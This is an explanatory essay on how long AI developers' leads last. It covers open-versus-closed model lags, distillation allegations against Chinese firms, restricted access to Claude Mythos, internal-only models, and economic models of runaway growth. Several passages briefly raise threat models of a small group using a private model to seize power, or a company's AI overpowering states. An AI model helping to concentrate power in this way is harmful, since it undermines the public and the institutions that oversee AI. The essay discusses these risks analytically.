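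That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the mobile network data cover everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Internet access and personal computers also arrived quickly, but developing economies use them only about half as intensively as advanced ones. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates overall, and their 2G estimates were usable for only 23 of 110 countries. They note that generative AI spread abroad within weeks, but this too is evidence of early arrival more than of intensive use.

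### Why some weapons are harder to copy

Military power can depend on a small number of weapons, so a rival may not need to spread a technology through its whole economy, but it does need to build the weapons and learn to fight with them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that this kind of imitation is harder the more an innovation costs and the more an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He tested the idea with statistics and case histories of battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

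Aircraft carriers required money and reorganisation. Navies had to train pilots, coordinate large air attacks and stop treating aircraft as scouts for battleships. Britain completed the first carrier with a full flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan did more to develop fleets built around carriers. More than a century later, the United States still has more large carriers than all other countries combined.

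Suicide bombing is cheap, but it spread unevenly. Newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not. Horowitz concludes that expensive innovations favour states that are already rich, whereas those that require reorganisation can help newcomers overtake established powers. An inventor may therefore lose its lead to a rival that reorganises better.

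Four innovations are a small sample, and an organisation's ability to change is hard to measure before it has succeeded or failed. The older militant groups may also have rejected suicide bombing because their supporters would not have tolerated it.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. It compares Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain completed the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and the paper judges that the J-20 was still inferior, especially in its engines, despite extensive Chinese spying.

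They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. A small fault in one part can disrupt many others. Engineers learn to prevent this through years of testing, and stolen blueprints don't record what they learned. In the early twentieth century, Germany could use skills and factories from its civilian industries to build battleships, but much of the knowledge behind a stealth fighter has no civilian equivalent.

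This is a detailed comparison of two cases, so it cannot show how often imitation fails. Governments also keep the performance of their best aircraft secret. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and flown newer designs. A rival may not need an equal fighter if it can destroy the leader's airfields with missiles.

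## How long leads between AI developers last

AI developers copy one another within months, whereas China took twelve years to follow an American stealth fighter with its own. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access. Researchers usually measure this gap because the release dates are public and outsiders can test both kinds of model. This gap is an imperfect guide to the lag between rival companies or countries, since a developer can publish one model and keep a better one private.

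### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method, counting days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and counts back to the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the gap between open and closed models is not simply a gap between China and the United States.

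The research organisation Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results, so its figure includes the wait between one open release and the next. Its index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

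For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. The margins of error are several points wide, so Kimi and Gemini might count as level under a more lenient test.

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models.

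Lags in hacking ability are somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and they contain no defenders.

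Both results compare GLM-5.2 with models released by February 2026. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open models would match them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber capabilities.

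Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by their "time horizon", using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which meant that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla makes and campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

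### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag has shrunk on some benchmarks and grown on others. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's general estimate rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that the measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On one popular index, open models had been catching up since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks and indices, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had fallen from fifteen months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The gap had not closed by 3 December, according to Raschka's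 93-day figure, which comes from a different index by the same testing firm.

Benchmarks also become less useful for measuring a lead once the leader scores close to the maximum. Its score can hardly rise, so followers catch up on that test even if the leader has moved on to harder work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the period since 2022 into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. The first era was about training larger models. The second was about reasoning, in which models work through a problem at length before answering, and the third is about agents that carry out tasks.

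Cloutier and colleagues found that a closed developer jumped ahead at the start of each era, and that open models took half as long to match that first model as they had in the previous era. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the choice of models and benchmarks was partly a matter of taste. Matching the model that began an era is also easier than matching the current leading model, which is usually better.

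Mozilla found that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. In November, however, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the leading closed models maintain that pace, open models will not catch up by doubling every 3.9 months.

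Progress has been uneven across skills. According to Mozilla, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a blind comparison of website code. But it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on a chess-style rating of professional work such as reports and analysis, which means experts would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The evidence for a shrinking lag is good for coding and reasonable for hacking, but weak for AI in general.

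### The leading developer keeps changing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. For about a year after GPT-4's release, no public model clearly surpassed it. First place has passed between developers often since then. Each model in this table scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the one above it, though many of the differences are smaller than the margin of error.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
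|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in front on 3 December 2026.

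The leading AI developers have changed much less than their ranking. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A newcomer with enough money can get close to them. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored about the same as o3. By Epoch's admittedly speculative estimates, training Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as training GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

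A capability can spread within months while the leading group stays ahead for years. A follower that is always four months behind eventually gets every capability the leader has but never takes the lead. Open-weight developers have usually been in this position since 2023. No single company has held first place for long since GPT-4, so the evidence for a lasting lead is much stronger for the leading group than for any one company in it.

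### How followers catch up

Better methods have let followers match old models with far less compute. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model in 2025 with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and V3.2 scored 20 points higher.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying. They can often rebuild a method from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model, several developers had built their own, sometimes with several times less compute. Just knowing that something works encourages rivals to put effort into it.

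Training time could account for much of the measured lag. Even a developer that understood a competitor's new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

Researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Samuel Slater did when he left the English textile industry for Rhode Island. But researchers move to the leading developers as well as away from them, and the richest companies can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

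Rivals also share suppliers. Most of them buy chips from Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Google designs for itself. A better chip therefore reaches several competitors at about the same time, though export controls exclude some. Companies that pay experts to write training material often sell it to several developers.

Leaders can use most of these routes too, since they can read followers' papers and study the models followers release. Epoch therefore doubts that copying methods and hiring staff can make up for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two prominent Chinese developers, combined.

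### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

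Epoch's newsletter estimates that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence it cites is patchy. The reduction is larger for narrow skills than for general ability. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of hard science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. The follower also has to do some trial-and-error training of its own, and copying a rival's answers doesn't help a developer overtake that rival.

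Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Both companies accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models (Stan 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They said that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also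 said that companies had used fraudulent accounts to disguise their requests. DeepSeek had become famous for training a model for $5.6 million, but the agencies said this figure left out the cost of the data the company had obtained through distillation.

American officials had already raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

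A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published evidence does not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

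Lags were already short before the alleged distillation campaigns, which the agencies date from late 2024. In July 2024, Meta released an open-weight model that Raschka puts only 71 days behind the leader. But Meta had far more compute than the Chinese companies, so its success doesn't show that they could have kept up without distillation. The best test would be for American companies to cut off access to their models. If the lag then grew, distillation was probably a large part of why it had been short.

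### The case against counting on a lead

If rivals can copy so quickly, a government may gain little by sacrificing other goals to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) applies this to safety rules, arguing that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. Many politicians and companies say that regulation would hand victory to a foreign rival, but according to Abiri they assume, without showing, that a lead will last. AI is largely software, which spreads easily, and the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

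The estimates from 2026 support Abiri's claim about how quickly particular capabilities spread. They offer less support for the idea that the gap is vanishing, since Epoch's general estimate has not fallen since 2023. A percentage difference in scores also doesn't show how long a follower needs to catch up, or what the leader can do in the meantime. A four-month lead may be too short to matter at today's pace, but it may be long enough if AI starts to improve much faster.

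### Why faster progress makes the same lead larger

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution used a simple model to explain how one project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while the leader keeps 12 of its own secret and the runner-up keeps 10. After three years the leader can use 336 innovations and the runner-up 330. The gap keeps growing because neither can use the other's secrets.

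Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research much more than leaks and spying, because spies would still be human and companies and governments would work much as they do now. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival that now needs a year to steal an idea might still need most of a year. He thought trailing developers would find it difficult to unite and share their secrets, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If they succeeded, their coalition would itself be a single project with a large lead.

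Kokotajlo's model fits today's industry only in part. It works best if the leader stops selling its best systems, and he thought investors might support a company for years while it withheld them. But the leading developers have sold access to most of their models, and rivals have distilled them. AI can also automate distillation, so copying may speed up more than he expected.

Cotra makes a similar argument about today's leading AI companies. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability. If a company is a few months ahead at about the time AI can match human researchers, she thinks there is a good chance it would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The police and the armed forces might then depend on that company for protection against its own AI.

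METR's figures make it possible to put numbers on this. If the leader's time horizon doubles every $D$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind on the same path, the leader can do tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

The table shows the result for a lag of four months.

| Doubling time | Leader's time horizon relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.2 times |
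| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

Suppose the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 32 hours, and the follower is four months behind. At the current pace of progress, the follower's model can do tasks of about 15 hours. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every month instead, the follower's model could do only two-hour tasks.

This assumes that copying doesn't speed up along with research. If both became 3.6 times faster, the lag would shrink from four months to about 1.1, and the leader's advantage would stay at 2.2 times. Recent history is weak evidence that faster progress doesn't shorten the lag this much. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months, so progress has roughly doubled in speed, while Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. But the lag for hacking fell over part of the same period.

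The calculation also applies a general lag to time horizons, which is reasonable because Mozilla's estimate from METR's data is 4.4 months. It assumes steady doubling throughout the lag. If progress sped up during those months, the gap would depend on how much the leader gained over the whole period.

The hardest step is inferring power from task length. METR mostly tests software tasks, and a model that can do tasks sixteen times as long does not make its owner sixteen times as powerful. Some goals may need only a model that can do two-hour tasks. Others, such as building weapons, may depend on factories that no model can speed up much. A sixteenfold gap would matter most if it let the leader do something decisive that the follower could not do at all.

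Cotra considers keeping several companies equally capable, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. If companies had to sell their best models, rivals could also keep distilling them, so their lag would be less likely to grow.

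## Whether early users of AI tools pull ahead

Forcing companies to sell their best models would give more people access to them, but people with the same tools don't all gain equally. Augmentation means using AI to raise what a person or organisation can do, rather than to replace them. If early users gain a lot from augmentation, and keep that gain after everyone else has the same tools, early access could bring lasting advantages even to people who never build a model.

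### Cities with early printing presses

The printing press was an earlier tool for intellectual work, and it spread slowly enough for economists to compare places that had it with places that didn't. Johannes Gutenberg developed it in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. The hardest part was casting the metal type, which required a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept the recipe secret, and the first known instructions weren't published until 1540. By 1500, about 11% of Europe's cities had a press.

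Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) found that cities with early printing presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, though they had grown no faster before they got presses. Living near a press mattered because books were heavy and damp ruined them, and carrying them 360 kilometres could raise their price by a fifth. Merchants learned from printed textbooks how to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and they met scholars and craftsmen in printers' workshops.

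After adjusting for factors such as ports, universities and political capitals, Dittmar estimates that an early press made a city about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, 30% larger by 1700 and 35% larger by 1800. Most of the extra growth came in the first century, though ports with early presses continued to grow faster until 1800. Cities with early presses but no port gained little in any century. Printing seems to have helped most where people could use what they learned in long-distance trade.

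Printers might have chosen cities that already had good prospects. To check, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, since the first printers spread outwards from there. This method gave an even larger effect, but estimated it very imprecisely. Morgan Kelly showed that variables that change smoothly across a map, as distance does, can produce false links. But the effect disappeared when Dittmar repeated the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, which makes a false link less likely here. The finding about ports is weaker, because it depends on only 16 ports with early presses.

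Being a third larger doesn't give a city control over its neighbours, and the printers' own position was not secure. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms up to 1600. When an owner who ran the firm died early, the firm's output fell sharply, new printers entered the city, and competition stayed higher afterwards. Established printers had apparently been keeping newcomers out, but their ability to do so depended on who ran the firm.

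### Who gains from using AI

Early experiments with generative AI suggested that it narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. In the best-known one, economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers, some of whom received a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15% on average. Novices and less skilled workers improved by about 30%, while the best workers barely gained. The tool was trained on successful conversations, so its suggestions taught beginners the best workers' habits. The beginners kept some of the improvement even when the tool was offline.

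A trial in Kenya found the opposite pattern. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners a GPT-4 business adviser. An earlier version of the paper described a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

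The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. A customer-service worker who accepts a good suggested reply has solved most of the problem. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits gets several plausible ideas and has to work out which suit the shop. AI may therefore help weaker workers most when they can use its answer as it is, and stronger workers most when they have to judge which advice to follow.

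Both studies used chatbots that are now several generations old. With agents, choosing the task and checking the result matter more. In November 2025 Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago reported that companies completed 39% more code changes after a popular programming tool made its agent the default. More experienced programmers accepted the agent's work somewhat more often, apparently because they gave it clearer plans. This suggests the same pattern as the Kenyan result, though programmers who accept more of an agent's code don't necessarily gain more from it.

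These experiments compare people who have a tool with people who don't. They provide much less evidence on whether the first group would stay ahead once the second had the same access. The customer-service result gives some reason to think that people keep the skills they learn with AI, but late users can learn those skills too, probably from a better tool.

### Firms and countries that use AI most

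Large firms have adopted AI much faster than small ones. In Eurostat's 2025 survey of EU businesses with at least ten employees, 20% used some form of AI, including 17% of small firms and 55% of large ones. The overall share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. Large firms have more data and can pay specialists, so these figures may reflect existing advantages more than new ones created by AI.

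Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened slightly during the year. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest rates, at above 60%. The rate in the United States, where the leading developers are based, was 28%. A country can therefore lead in building AI without leading in using it, as Jeffrey Ding would expect. These figures don't measure how intensively people use AI, and poor countries fell behind in intensity of use with earlier technologies.

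Money limits how much AI people can use, as well as whether they use it at all. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes running out of usage on a $20-a-month plan when the $100 plan offered five times as much. He argues that if AI agents end up managing people's money and dealing with officials for them, richer people will be able to get more done, and the gap between rich and poor will become harder to close. His argument depends on compute staying expensive and on the extra usage being worth much more than the basic amount, neither of which is certain.

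### Claude Mythos and chosen partners

Until 2026, anyone who could pay could usually use the leading models soon after their developers finished them. That changed in April, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The company gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

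Access then widened in stages:

- In early April, about 50 partners had the model. None of the organisations on the first list was outside the United States, according to Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*.
- On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than fifteen countries.
- A week later, the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse (South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) carried the news).

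The partners' head start over the public was about two months. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Much of the benefit went to other people, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

The US government soon showed that it could take access away. In mid-June it imposed export controls during a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, while some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), and it later lifted the controls. Leicht also reports an executive order that gives the government exclusive access to frontier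 models for up to 30 days before their public release.

By November the restriction was narrower. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit some work in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction therefore matters very little to most users but a lot to a security team without approval.

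Leicht worries that if a two-month delay became normal for every new model, American firms could use each head start to cut costs, make the easiest discoveries first or spy on competitors, and that these gains would quickly compound. In fields such as financial trading and cyberattack, even a good model may lose to a slightly better one. Countries without a frontier developer would become a "permanent periphery", comfortable by today's standards but with little influence.

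At the pace METR measured in November, a two-month delay lets the favoured users' models do tasks about 1.5 times as long as everyone else's can. That ratio stays the same as long as the delay and the pace do. The advantage grows only if the favoured users turn each head start into something that others can't get later, such as a patent, a customer base or a rival's secrets. This is plausible in Leicht's examples, but Glasswing provides little evidence of it, because the partners mostly used their time to repair software. Leicht also mentions media reports that the National Security Agency may have used Mythos for cyberattacks. If so, the agency could have stolen information that is still valuable now that others have similar models.

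Leicht wants other countries to respond by securing access to the best models and using them widely, rather than by shutting out American AI. If they shut it out, their firms would have to work with worse tools and would then need protection from foreign competitors too.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI companies' own staff get new models before any partner. Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Project Glasswing began. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of them, a research version of Claude, had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

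*The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A subscriber on a $200-a-month plan could get about 3 million in that time. Any medium-sized company could afford the larger amount, which Parekh prices at roughly $1,250 at the highest public rates, but outsiders can't buy access to the model that Anthropic's staff used.

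Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with a debate inside the two companies about whether that should become permanent. Many employees no longer believe the best internal models are safe to release. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The companies could still sell products built with an internal model, for example in science or business, without letting customers use the model directly.

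The employees are concerned about safety, but this arrangement would also change who benefits from AI. The companies would decide what outsiders could use AI for, and rivals would find distillation harder. A small group with sole access to such a model might use it to seize power. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

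### Does slow adoption limit the advantage?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reason to doubt that a few months' early access matters much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Once a model can do something, people still have to build useful products with it, learn to trust them, and reorganise their work. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation slows adoption further.

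A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI loses little by getting a model two months late. The Kenyan trial weakly supports this, since access alone did not improve the average business.

But a laboratory that uses its own AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators. It builds the tool, decides when it is good enough, and can change its working methods immediately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's systems before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. In the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

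Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates their productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

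Controlled tasks give firmer evidence. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another project, two researchers and a team of Claude agents each worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

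So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. It still has some force, because laboratories face delays too. Anthropic expects human review to hold up development if Claude writes code faster than people can check it, and its staff still choose better goals than Claude does. A faster laboratory would also have to sell its models to hospitals that are slow to adopt them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will improve itself until it is capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. How quickly laboratories have adopted AI so far can't settle whether this forecast is right.

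Anthropic has begun to limit its own head start. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. He also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits to a tension in the company's strategy, because leading gives it more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

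Fourteen days is short even compared with the gaps between American developers, who Amodei says are "rarely more than a few months apart". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 14-day waits throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits for six generations of models would add up to 84 days, and considers that hopelessly inadequate.

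The wait also does little to help people outside the AI labs. A rival developer with a nearly equal model could gain up to two weeks on Anthropic with each generation, but a company or country without such a model would catch up only if Anthropic released its model.

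## When an AI lead would widen instead of shrink: two models

Leading AI developers are a few months apart, and the record so far doesn't show that gap steadily growing or shrinking. Anyone who expects an early lead to end in domination needs to explain why the gap would start to widen. Two economic models describe ways this could happen. In the first, AI makes large economies grow faster than small ones. In the second, a lead in AI technology helps a country use AI more widely and build more hardware, both of which extend that lead.

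### When larger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

Ordinary exponential growth would not have this effect. Suppose one economy has a size of 2 and another a size of 1, and both grow by 3% a year. Both double about every 23 years, so the first stays twice as large as the second.

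Davidson thinks AI could change this because an economy could use its output to make more workers. A rich country today can't quickly produce more people, however much it spends. If AI and robots could do every job, more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

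Here $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size, $t$ is time in years and $k$ is a constant. The economy's growth rate is $k$ times its current size. If $k$ is 0.01, the economy of size 2 initially grows at 2% a year and the economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |

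Under this equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 50. Real growth would run into physical limits first, so the equation is useful only for showing why the ratio changes.

The leader doesn't need a large advantage at the start. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy that is 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. In the same way, a lead of a few months between AI developers becomes a large gap in capability when progress speeds up.

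As Davidson acknowledges, most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. His argument depends on physical work speeding up as well as thinking, since an economy can't double every two years without doubling its factories.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, and the other countries had similar AI and kept trading with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow that of the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Above that threshold it can also bargain hard, because it can refuse any deal that would let the others keep up without falling behind itself.

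Davidson finds it plausible that AI could take the United States past 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and a country that starts at 1% has much more room to multiply its share than the United States, which starts at 25%.

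An alliance could reach the threshold sooner. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output, but losing any one of them would take the group below 50%.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year it would soon recover. It could also avoid an outright fall by withdrawing from trade gradually. But this example has both sides losing the same proportion, and a leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers could easily lose more than the other side.

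### Diffusion and precedent

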